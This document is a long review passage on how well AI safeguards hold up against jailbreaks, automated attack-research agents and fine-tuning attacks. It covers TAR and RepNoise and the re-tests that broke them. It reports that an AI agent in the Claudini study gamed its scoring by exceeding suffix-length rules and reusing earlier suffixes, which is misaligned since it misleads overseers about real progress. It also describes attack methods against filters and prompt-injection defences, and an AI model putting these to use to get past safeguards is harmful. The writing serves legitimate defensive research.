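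Qi et al. and Lermen et al. each fine-tuned the same Llama 2-Chat models that had resisted persuasion so well, and this removed most of the models' refusals. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of tamper resistance.

Testing by the UK AI Security Institute is also evidence against capability as the main source of resistance to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies (2025) reports that differences in models' capability scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The corresponding *R*² for Panfilov and colleagues' targets was 0.83, after they excluded the four early Llama models. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Panfilov and colleagues used a fixed set of automated attacks, while the institute did its own testing. Davies attributes the improvements in safety to engineering investment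 rather than greater intelligence.

An attacker's success also depends on how much time they have. Panfilov and colleagues predict from their curve that human testers will succeed less often as models overtake them in capability. They assign a human an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which would give a success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. That prediction assumes the same methods and a similar number of attempts. The institute broke every system it tested, according to Davies, though the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A low success rate over 25 attempts may therefore mean only that the attacker needs more time.

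### Small attackers trained for the task

The capability-gap curve uses general knowledge as a proxy for jailbreaking skill, but training can improve that skill without improving general knowledge. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained small models solely to find prompts that make a particular target model behave in a chosen way.

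An investigator agent learns to work backwards from a reply to a prompt that could produce it. The researchers first sent ordinary prompts to the target, recorded its replies and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its reply. They then gave the investigator harmful replies that they wanted the target to produce. It proposed several prompts for each reply, and the researchers measured how likely each prompt was to produce it. They trained the investigator further to favour the more effective prompts. They could also repeat this stage with a penalty for strategies the investigator had already found, which pushed it to find different ones.

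An investigator based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had 25 prompts for each of 50 harmful requests and succeeded on all of them against a target of the same size. A one-billion-parameter investigator succeeded on 84% of harmful requests against the same target, which was eight times its size. The smaller investigator succeeded every time in an easier test, where the goal was only to elicit exact harmful sentences such as threats.

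On Panfilov and colleagues' median curve, an 84% success rate corresponds to a capability gap of about 1.4, which is the gap between an attacker that scores 73% on MMLU-Pro and a target that scores 40%. The one-billion-parameter investigator did about as well as the curve predicts for an attacker with that advantage, even though it was far less capable than its target. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges, and Li and colleagues note that their judge was prone to some false positives, but the difference is large enough to matter despite these problems.

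The investigators were trained against one target model, and their success against others varied. Prompts that the 8-billion-parameter investigator had learned to write for Llama 3.1 8B also worked on 98% of the requests with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, but on at most 28% with GPT-4o and 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that success may have come from jailbreaks written by users, since the first stage of training used real chatbot conversations that might have contained them. With synthetic conversations instead, the success rate was still 88% for Llama 3.3, but at most 8% for GPT-4o and zero for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

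The method also needs more access to the target model than ordinary jailbreaking does, because it uses the target's token probabilities to measure how likely a prompt makes a given reply. Anyone can compute these probabilities with an open-weight model, but a hosted service can withhold them. The training used 5,000 harmful examples and ran on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

The capability gap predicts fairly well how attackers with general abilities and written instructions will do, but it doesn't set a minimum level of intelligence for breaking a model. Given these results, a developer can't treat a target as safe just because it is smarter than the available attackers. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not account for a weak model trained specially for jailbreaking, though they add that such attackers often do poorly against newer targets.

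General capability could still matter indirectly. Instead of doing the persuading itself, a capable agent could train a specialised attacker, which involves choosing the data, running the training and fixing whatever goes wrong, or it could write a new attack algorithm.

### Tests on newer models

All the target models in these experiments are now old, so the exact success rates are weak evidence about current models. PAIR's targets were from 2023 and early 2024, and the newest in the studies by Hagendorff, Panfilov and their colleagues were from the first half of 2025. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak, while others have not.

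FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test. The testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for either model for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. Such a wide spread among leading models is more evidence that resistance depends heavily on what each developer does.

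*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no human expert involved. The testers counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. The models resisted most attacks, but Opus 4.8 still produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers, Fable 5 produced 620 and Fable 5.1 produced 1,282, across every category of harm in the test.

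The two results for Fable 5 are compatible. FAR.AI looked for a reliable way to get help with a few very dangerous subjects, where developers concentrate their safeguards. The automated campaign counted every harmful answer, including those in less protected areas. The first result is relevant to an attacker who needs a long series of answers about biological weapons. Someone who wants one milder harmful answer may need only a few tries.

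Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks in the automated campaign came from attacks in which the attacker model rewrote its prompt after a refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Chao and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that many short attempts worked well. An attacker model seems to gain more from trying a different approach than from refining one that has failed.

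A newer target model may also give better answers once it has been jailbroken. Elaborate jailbreak prompts can distract a model and make its answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured this effect with 28 jailbreaks, five benchmarks and five frontier models. On four of the five benchmarks, more capable models lost less accuracy. Accuracy fell more on tasks that required complex reasoning. More capable models may be harder to jailbreak, but developers can't count on a successful jailbreak to make the answers worse.

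### Filters outside the model

A jailbreak does not change the target's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same safety training and the attack does not affect other users. An attacker who relies on jailbreaks must therefore get past the safeguards again each time, while one who has fine-tuned a model can keep using the altered copy. The developer of a hosted model can also filter requests and answers, look for suspicious accounts and train later versions to resist the prompts that worked.

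Filters on answers are well suited to attacks that rely on persuasion. An attacker can make each message in a gradual conversation look innocent, but the target eventually has to write the harmful material, usually in plain language that a classifier can recognise. Hagendorff and colleagues note that their three judge models could filter answers by blocking any that score at or near the top of the scale, but they consider this impractical because of the computation and delay involved. The smaller classifiers that developers already use need much less computation.

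The researchers tested a simpler defence, which adds a fixed instruction to every message the target receives. The instruction is to refuse firmly if any earlier message asked for harmful material or steered the conversation towards it. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only 5 of 900 messages led to a top-scoring answer, and the average score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 in the main experiment. The researchers did not measure how often the instruction would make a target refuse legitimate requests. They also assumed that the attacker could not remove or change it, which is true only when the developer controls the system.

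Attackers can target the filters too. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* includes tests of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that can produce universal jailbreaks against safeguards in deployed systems. Filters still make jailbreaking harder, especially in the areas that developers protect most. Davies reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

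None of this protects a model whose weights the attacker holds. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

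## An AI agent that designs new attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent write attack algorithms, run them and revise them based on the results. Each algorithm is a program that searches for an input that makes a model give a chosen answer, so the agent never had to write a jailbreak itself. By contrast, PAIR's attacker model could only rewrite prompts within a fixed procedure, and Heretic could only adjust the numbers in fixed formulas.

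### Searching for an input with gradients

The algorithms belong to the same family as GCG, the 2023 method that searches for strings of odd-looking text. The attacker picks an answer and adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the request. The algorithm then looks for the suffix that makes the chosen answer most likely, which means the one with the lowest loss:

loss = − sum of log P(answer token | request, suffix, earlier answer tokens)

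Suppose the chosen answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. The whole answer has a probability of 0.004 and a loss of about 5.5. If a different suffix raises the first probability to 0.2, the whole answer's probability rises to 0.08 and the loss falls to about 2.5. Fine-tuning reduces the same kind of loss by changing the weights, whereas these algorithms change only the input. For a jailbreak, the chosen answer can be just an agreeable opening, as in prefilling.

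Someone with the model's weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if the token at each position in the suffix were replaced. The estimate is rough, because gradients describe tiny changes and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, as *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) explains, then measures the true loss for a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process. Other methods put a blend of many tokens at each position, adjust the blend smoothly and gradually narrow it down to one token.

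### The research loop

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code with access to a GPU cluster. It started with the code and results of more than 30 published attacks. In each round, it read the earlier results, proposed a new algorithm, programmed it, ran it within a fixed compute limit and used the loss to plan the next round, which began automatically. People had collected the published attacks, defined the loss and set the limits. They also decided when to switch to another target model, and could step in if the agent got stuck or started to cheat.

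The agent produces a program that anyone can run on new requests without the agent, whereas a model that writes prompts has to start again for each request. The loss also gives the agent more to learn from than a judge's verdict does, because it shows small improvements even while every attack is still failing. Panfilov and colleagues consider this kind of research especially suitable for automation because of this feedback and because the published attacks are strong starting points. The agent may also be less likely to refuse than a conversational attacker, since it writes optimisation code and no harmful text.

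The loop was cheap to run. Each run used five data-centre GPUs and an ordinary coding-agent subscription costing between $20 and $200. A later run with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took about 19 minutes per experiment, or roughly 32 hours for 100 experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, computing for those 100 experiments would cost about $320.

### Results on new requests and new models

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that reasons about a message and labels it safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the filter labelled a harmful message safe. In the first run, the agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, with a limit of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each attempt. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 requests the agent had not seen, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10^17 FLOPs for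 each. A GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second would need 10 seconds for the smaller budget and 50 minutes for the larger one.

The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama trained to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user. The agent developed its algorithms on three smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and never worked on Meta-SecAlign itself. During development, the agent tried to make the smaller models output random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can only lower the loss by searching better. In the final test, the algorithms had to make Meta-SecAlign output one particular word instead of following the user's instruction.

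| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to develop the algorithm | The same filter | Three other models |
| Test cases | 40 new harmful requests | 50 new user instructions |
| Compute per test case | 3 × 10^17 FLOPs | 10^18 FLOPs |
| Best agent-designed algorithm | 80% | 100% |
| Best existing algorithm | Under 50% | 82% |

The success rates come from the revised version of *Claudini*. In the original version of March 2026, Panfilov and colleagues reported 40% against the filter, compared with at most 10% for existing methods, and 100% against Meta-SecAlign, compared with 56%. Existing methods did much better in the revised version. The agent led in both versions, but the size of its lead depends on how well researchers run the older attacks.

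The result on Meta-SecAlign shows that an algorithm developed on some models can work on another. It doesn't show that the suffixes transfer, because the algorithm searched for each one using Meta-SecAlign's own weights. One of the development models, Llama-2-7B, also comes from Meta, so the target wasn't completely unrelated to them. The attacks also supplied tokens directly, and some of the sequences change when converted to text and back, so an attacker who can only plant text on a web page might succeed less than 100% of the time.

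One experiment defeated a filter and the other defeated a defence against hidden instructions. Neither tested whether a model would stop refusing. The attack on the filter matters most when a company puts GPT-OSS-Safeguard in front of a hosted model, where an attacker can't switch it off. The attacker could then search for suffixes on a private copy of the filter and send them to the company's service. They would still need a jailbreak for the model behind the filter, and a suffix that doesn't stop the jailbreak from working.

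### New ideas, recombination and tuning

Panfilov and colleagues write that they found nothing fundamentally new in the agent's algorithms. The one that reached 100% on Meta-SecAlign combines ADC, a 2024 method that blends tokens, with another 2024 technique that weakens part of the gradient signal. A separate run with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, produced the same combination with different numerical settings. An attacker could therefore probably do this research without a hosted model, whose developer might notice and block it.

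The best algorithm from the first run against the filter also combined two published methods. It added a schedule that replaced more tokens at a time early in the search than near the end. A later algorithm regularly scrambled part of its best suffix and searched again from there to escape dead ends. Panfilov and colleagues regard such escape mechanisms as the main source of new ideas, though optimisation researchers have long used the same technique on other problems.

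Most of the agent's versions changed only numerical settings, including at least 86 of the 124 versions in the random-sequence experiment. But tuning alone doesn't explain the results. The researchers used Optuna, a statistical program that searches for good settings, to tune 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The agent reached a lower loss than Optuna's best by its sixth experiment, and eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

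That tenfold advantage was on the random sequences used for development. On new sequences, it was smaller and varied between models. The table gives the loss (lower is better) for one of the agent's two best algorithms, for the existing method with the best average (a tuned version of I-GCG, a successor to GCG), and for whichever existing method did best on each model.

| Model | Used in the agent's search | Agent's algorithm | Tuned I-GCG | Best existing method for that model |
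|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | Yes | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | No | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Average | | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.00 |

The agent's algorithm beat tuned I-GCG on four of the five models, including both models the agent had not used. On Llama-2-7B, it did worse than even the original, untuned GCG, which had a loss of 4.15. An attacker who could pick the best existing method for each model would come close to the agent's average. That comparison favours the older methods, because nobody knows in advance which one will do best. But the older methods were also at a disadvantage, because Optuna tuned them only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent worked on three models.

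After about 95 versions in the first run against the filter, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points to find a lucky one, and started new searches from suffixes it had already found. Almost half of the run's 189 versions used such tricks. They cut the development loss from 1.188 to 0.028 but were no better on new requests. Reusing a suffix that works might still suit a real attacker who only wants to get one request past a filter.

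Panfilov and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what research agents can do, because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would look at partial results and investigate failures. That claim is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also didn't measure the effect of a capability gap, since the agent was far more capable than every target.

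### Research loops without access to the weights

Claudini's algorithms need gradients, so they don't work directly on closed models. Other teams have used similar loops to develop attacks that need only prompts. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 edit a program that generates jailbreak prompts. These prompts beat the strongest existing collection by an average of 17 points on models that the agent had not attacked during development. Producing two sets of 200 prompts cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

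Gautam and colleagues also tested how much the freedom to write code contributes by running the agent for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 with three levels of freedom. In the later rounds, the average success rate was 46% when the agent could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole program. Rewriting the program made high success rates more consistent but hardly raised the best single-round rate, which was 85%, compared with 83% when the agent could change only numbers and templates.

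Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend the result most directly in *RedDarwin*. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had an agent based on Moonshot's Kimi K3 revise them. The revisions improved 44 of the 47 and raised the average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. For example, an attack that replaced words with emoji went from 0.5% to 60.5%. The agent also combined pairs of attacks, and the combinations beat the better of the two originals by 10.7 points on average. This supports Panfilov and colleagues' view that existing attacks have a lot of unused potential.

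Those averages come from the requests and models the agent used during development. For a fairer test, Ma and colleagues took the strongest original and revised attacks, fixed their settings and tried them on new requests. On three models the agent had not used, the revised attacks averaged 64.6% and the originals 37.5%. One new attack fell from 96.5% in development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a high score in development does not reliably predict how well an attack will work on a particular model.

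Coding agents that could choose among the attacks and adapt them succeeded within ten queries per request on all 50 requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, but Ma and colleagues used StrongREJECT questions, which are generally less dangerous than FAR.AI's, and the model is probably less well protected against them. They also developed the attacks partly on GPT-5.6 Luna, a related model that may share some of Sol's weaknesses.

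The results also depended on which agent ran the attacks. In a smaller test of 20 requests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, access to the improved attacks raised Kimi K3's success rate from 25% to 75%, but Grok 4.6's only from 30% to 50%.

### Automated research as a minimum test for defences

Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed set of old attacks, but the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences by tailoring attacks to them with gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human effort. Panfilov and colleagues propose that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed through automated research. They argue that if a defence fails this test, claims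 that it is robust are not credible.

The proposal is a sound minimum standard, because a defence that fails it can be broken by a cheap and largely unsupervised attack. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the agents so far have mostly recombined known methods, and a defence that survives them could still fail against a person with a new idea. The standard also needs a compute limit, since a search that fails within one budget may succeed with a larger one.

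In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on Claudini, applied the test to their own defence against prompt injection. The defence teaches parts of the model to pay less attention to text from untrusted sources. They had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds adapting Claudini's best attack to the defence, then ran the resulting attack on 100 cases from each of two benchmarks.

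The attack still succeeded in half the cases, but needed about three times as much compute as against the undefended model, GPT-OSS-20B. On one benchmark, the amount rose from about 2.2 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^16 FLOPs. On a GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second, that is ten minutes instead of four. A different attack, which used reinforcement learning without access to the weights, succeeded in 97% of cases without the defence and at most 10% with it. If Shilov and colleagues had reported only that attack, the defence would have seemed to nearly solve the problem. The automated research showed that someone with the weights could still get past it with little extra compute.

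Most research groups can afford a single search, but a fair comparison requires a separate search against every defence, and a new one whenever a defence changes. *RATION* (2026) allowed up to 200 runs per task for attacks on its own defence but did not tailor attacks to the defences it was compared with, and acknowledges that this may make those defences look stronger than they are. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* tailored attacks to every defence, with at most 10 rounds each. Defences reported to survive adaptive attacks may therefore have been tested with very different amounts of effort. *AutoDojo* (2026) keeps costs down by giving a language model a small number of queries to improve each attack. Some defences still offered protection in its tests, especially those that rely on the design of the surrounding system.

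Defenders can also use the findings to make repairs. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent research attacks in a loop against the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which were running three other companies' models. Before each attack, the attacking agent had to write down why it should work and what evidence would prove that explanation wrong. On new cases, its attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. Mao and colleagues used stronger models to develop their own attacks, which may explain some of that lead. On one of the three benchmarks, replaying the published attacks worked slightly better than using the new ones.

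The written explanations showed which condition each attack depended on. Patches that removed those conditions cut the attacks' success rate on one benchmark by 41 points, 14 more than the best general-purpose defence. These patches also need testing against new attacks. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a system that writes its own defences after observing one fail, and reports that these defences were less effective once the attacker adapted.

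## Training models to resist fine-tuning: TAR and its re-tests

Llama 2-Chat lost most of its refusals within six steps of fine-tuning. A developer could try to prevent this by finding weights that work normally but are slow to fine-tune for harmful use. Anyone who downloaded the model could still fine-tune it, but they would need more data, compute or skill to make it harmful while keeping it useful.

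### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed a defence of this kind. Their goal was that an attacker should do no better by starting from the released model than from an untrained one:

advantage = best score from the released model − best score from an untrained model

Both scores are for the harmful task, and the attacker has the same data and tries the same range of training methods in each case. If the advantage is zero or less, the released model has not helped the attacker.

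Henderson and colleagues simulated the attacker during training. In each round, their program fine-tuned a copy of the model on the harmful task, then changed the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would work less well. It also trained the original on a useful task so that the model kept some value. This is a form of meta-learning, which is training that shapes how a model will learn later. Meta-learning is usually used to make models learn faster, but here it made the model learn the harmful task more slowly.

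The test used a very small version of BERT, an early language model. The goal was to keep the model useful for identifying people's professions from their biographies while blocking its use for identifying their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns in the biographies with "they". Even after trying 50 combinations of training settings, a simulated attacker got about the same results on gender from the protected model as from an untrained one. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to achieve this, although the attacker could train for up to 1,000. A simpler method, which tried to remove the gender information without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect.

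Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this was a small demonstration, and they left attacks that use adapters (small added components like those in LoRA) for later work. Their method also requires the developer to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### How TAR works

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies the idea to a modern chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues describe two versions in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. One protects the model's refusals. The other, which takes up most of the paper, tries to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks from the trained model (called unlearning) and to stop fine-tuning from restoring it.

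The knowledge version begins with an ordinary safeguard. It trains the model to turn its activations for text on the hazardous subject into random noise, while continuing to predict other text well. Fine-tuning can easily undo this, so TAR then repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. At several points along the way, measure how well the copy resists recovering the hazardous knowledge.
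3. Measure how well the original weights still handle harmless text.
4. Change the original weights to improve both measurements, and discard the copy.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the change to the original weights is the outer loop. Over 750 rounds, the developer pays for about 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning. The outer loop tries to minimise a total with two parts:

total loss = λ₁ × average over attacks of *R*(attack(*θ*)) + λ₂ × *A*(*θ*)

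Here *θ* is the weights the developer will release, and attack(*θ*) is the weights after a simulated attack. The resistance loss *R* is low if the attacked copy still lacks the hazardous knowledge. The ability loss *A* is low if the model works normally before any attack. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts, and were 4 and 1 in the main knowledge experiments.

The ability loss is computed on harmless text and is the sum of the usual prediction error and the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the loop began. The second term penalizes changes in how the model processes ordinary subjects.

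For the resistance loss, Tamirisa and colleagues used negative entropy. The entropy of a model's prediction is

entropy = − sum over tokens of *p* × ln(*p*)

and is highest when every token is equally likely. With four possible tokens at 25% each, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. If the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.17. Minimising negative entropy therefore produces weights from which an attacked copy still guesses almost at random when it reads hazardous text.

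Maximising entropy kept the attacker's training loss high throughout the simulated attack. When the researchers tried the more obvious approach of maximising that loss directly, the model learned to make it rise sharply in the first few steps, after which it quickly fell again. The refusal version uses a different resistance loss, which is low if the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers.

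It would take a lot of computation to calculate exactly how changing the original weights would affect the weights at the end of a 64-step attack, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0 and a simulated attack moves it to 2.6. If lowering the weight slightly from 2.6 would reduce the resistance loss, TAR lowers the original weight, perhaps to 1.9, and simulates the next attack from there. This ignores that the attack would go differently from 1.9, but repeating the process partly corrects for that.

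### The original results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the dangerous material but leave out the material itself. Guessing gives a score of 25%.

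| WMDP subject | Undefended model | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | Best other defence after attacks (average) | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 24.0% | 31.3% | 57.2% | 67.3% → 54.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.2% | 27.6% | 42.3% | 68.2% → 57.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 39.4% | 68.2% → 55.8% |

Other defences lost most of their effect under these attacks, while models trained with TAR still scored close to the level of guessing. In one attack on the biosecurity version, the training loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps. A loss of 7 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−7, or about one in 1,100.

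The protection lowered general knowledge scores by 10 to 12 percentage points, measured on the MMLU subjects unrelated to the one removed. The developer can adjust the balance between protection and general knowledge through λ₁. In later biosecurity experiments, reducing λ₁ from 4 to 1 raised the general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised the average biosecurity score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

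Legitimate users could still fine-tune the model. Training it on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But if a user's data happened to include text on the hazardous subject, training could also damage the model's other abilities.

The original paper's results were much weaker for refusal, the kind of safety training that fine-tuning most often removes. Across five fine-tuning attacks, TAR reduced the average share of requests that Llama 3 answered harmfully only from 72.5% to 63.9%. It also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

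### Repeating the same attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported the first detailed outside test in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The team included Peter Henderson, who had helped to propose self-destructing models. They tested the biosecurity version of TAR, using the weights its developers had released, and a second defence called RepNoise.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues introduced RepNoise in *Representation Noising* (2024). The method trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. They reported that a protected Llama 2-Chat still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

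Qi and colleagues first reran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using the original code and settings and changing only the random order of the training data. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were accurate reports of single runs, but an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best run.

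RepNoise had the same weakness. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs in several tests made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended model after an attack.

As with jailbreaks, repeated attempts favour the attacker, so a developer who reports a single run or the average of several can make a defence look much stronger than it would be in practice.

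Tamirisa and colleagues later found an error that helps explain the difference. A standard software library had overridden their choice of random orders, so the data orders in their tests were a subset of those they had used to train the defence. After the correction, TAR held up consistently for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but by 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order of the data. They now report an average biosecurity score of 35.2% after 26 attacks, up from the original 31.3%. *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a master's thesis at MIT, also reports that the same attack can succeed from some random starting points and fail from others.

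*Representation Noising* had reported a similar problem with its own method, RepNoise. It describes the method as very sensitive to its settings, including the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) confirms this, reporting RepNoise harmfulness scores of 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2 for three seeds in the same test. The scores of BECON, a newer defence, ranged only from 32.9 to 34.3. The two defences had almost the same average in that test, and BECON did better in a second one, but a comparison based on the first seed alone would have favoured RepNoise by a wide margin in both tests.

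### Small changes that break the defence

Qi and colleagues then made small changes to the attacks. Attacks on both defences became more reliable when the researchers replaced the original training program with a widely used one, and also when they changed how the attack's learning rate, the size of its steps, varied over time.

They found the second change by looking at how TAR stopped an attack. In the first few steps, the training loss jumped and the gradients became extremely large, which probably pushed the weights so far that the model stopped working properly. If TAR depends on this early instability, an attacker can defeat it by starting more gently. With a gentler start, the jump largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the biosecurity knowledge in every run.

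TAR also offered little protection against LoRA, as the original paper had reported. LoRA accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks, so it hardly affected the average. Suppose 26 attacks leave the model guessing at 25%, and two restore its full score of 70%. The average is then 28.2%, which looks like a successful defence even though an attacker could restore the full score by choosing either of those two attacks. Qi and colleagues also point out that 20 of the 28 biosecurity attacks were variations of one approach on one dataset, so the average is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

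Some of the knowledge was recoverable without fine-tuning. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, the score rose above 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous text in the data they had used to preserve harmless abilities. They cleaned the data and trained a new version that no longer had the problem. However, Qi and colleagues found that the new version treated ordinary biology questions as dangerous. It also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama 3 would have refused.

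The strongest evidence that neither defence had removed the information comes from fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model only on the text that TAR had deliberately preserved, and its biosecurity score largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples brought back much of the harmful behaviour. The training data could not have taught the models the missing information, so that information must still have been in the weights.

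Some of the original attacks on TAR still failed in some runs, and an unlucky or inexperienced attacker might give up. Qi and colleagues accept that defences like TAR may make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be useful by itself. They object to claims that these defences stop determined attackers, who need to succeed only once.

### Claimed and confirmed resistance

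Casper and colleagues observe the same pattern across the field. Papers on new defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test the defences, the best results hold for only several hundred steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps, so the best defences seem to have made some progress, but they usually greatly reduce the model's knowledge and fluency.

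The size of the gap is uncertain because examples and steps are different units, and one step usually processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples per batch, 10,000 examples make about 313 steps, so a claim about 10,000 examples could agree with a test that confirms 300 steps. The difference is real for TAR because both figures are in steps. The original claim was resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, while the corrected tests support consistent resistance for 500.

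Several hundred fine-tuning steps is a low barrier, since even thousands may cost only tens of dollars. But if a defence makes most attempts fail, finding an attack that works could cost more than running it.

*TamperTest* describes another way to measure resistance, which is to track a model's safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combine them into a single score. Most evaluations test a model only before and after the attack. With this measure, two models that end up equally harmful can get different scores if one resisted for longer.

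### TamperBench: the same search for every model

Defences are difficult to compare when each paper chooses its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench to test every model with the same ones. They tested 21 open-weight models with nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, including three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, and two fine-tuned it on harmless data to imitate accidental damage. The ninth did not change the weights but altered the model's internal representations as it ran.

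For each pair of model and attack, software made up to 40 attempts to find the best settings that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. A defence therefore could not pass just because one set of training choices failed against it.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores (the highest from any of the nine attacks) above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning that set helpfulness against safety was the most effective attack on 14 of the models, but plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective on average, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.84.

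Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. TAR did best of these in the worst case, lowering the score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of the difference to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers.

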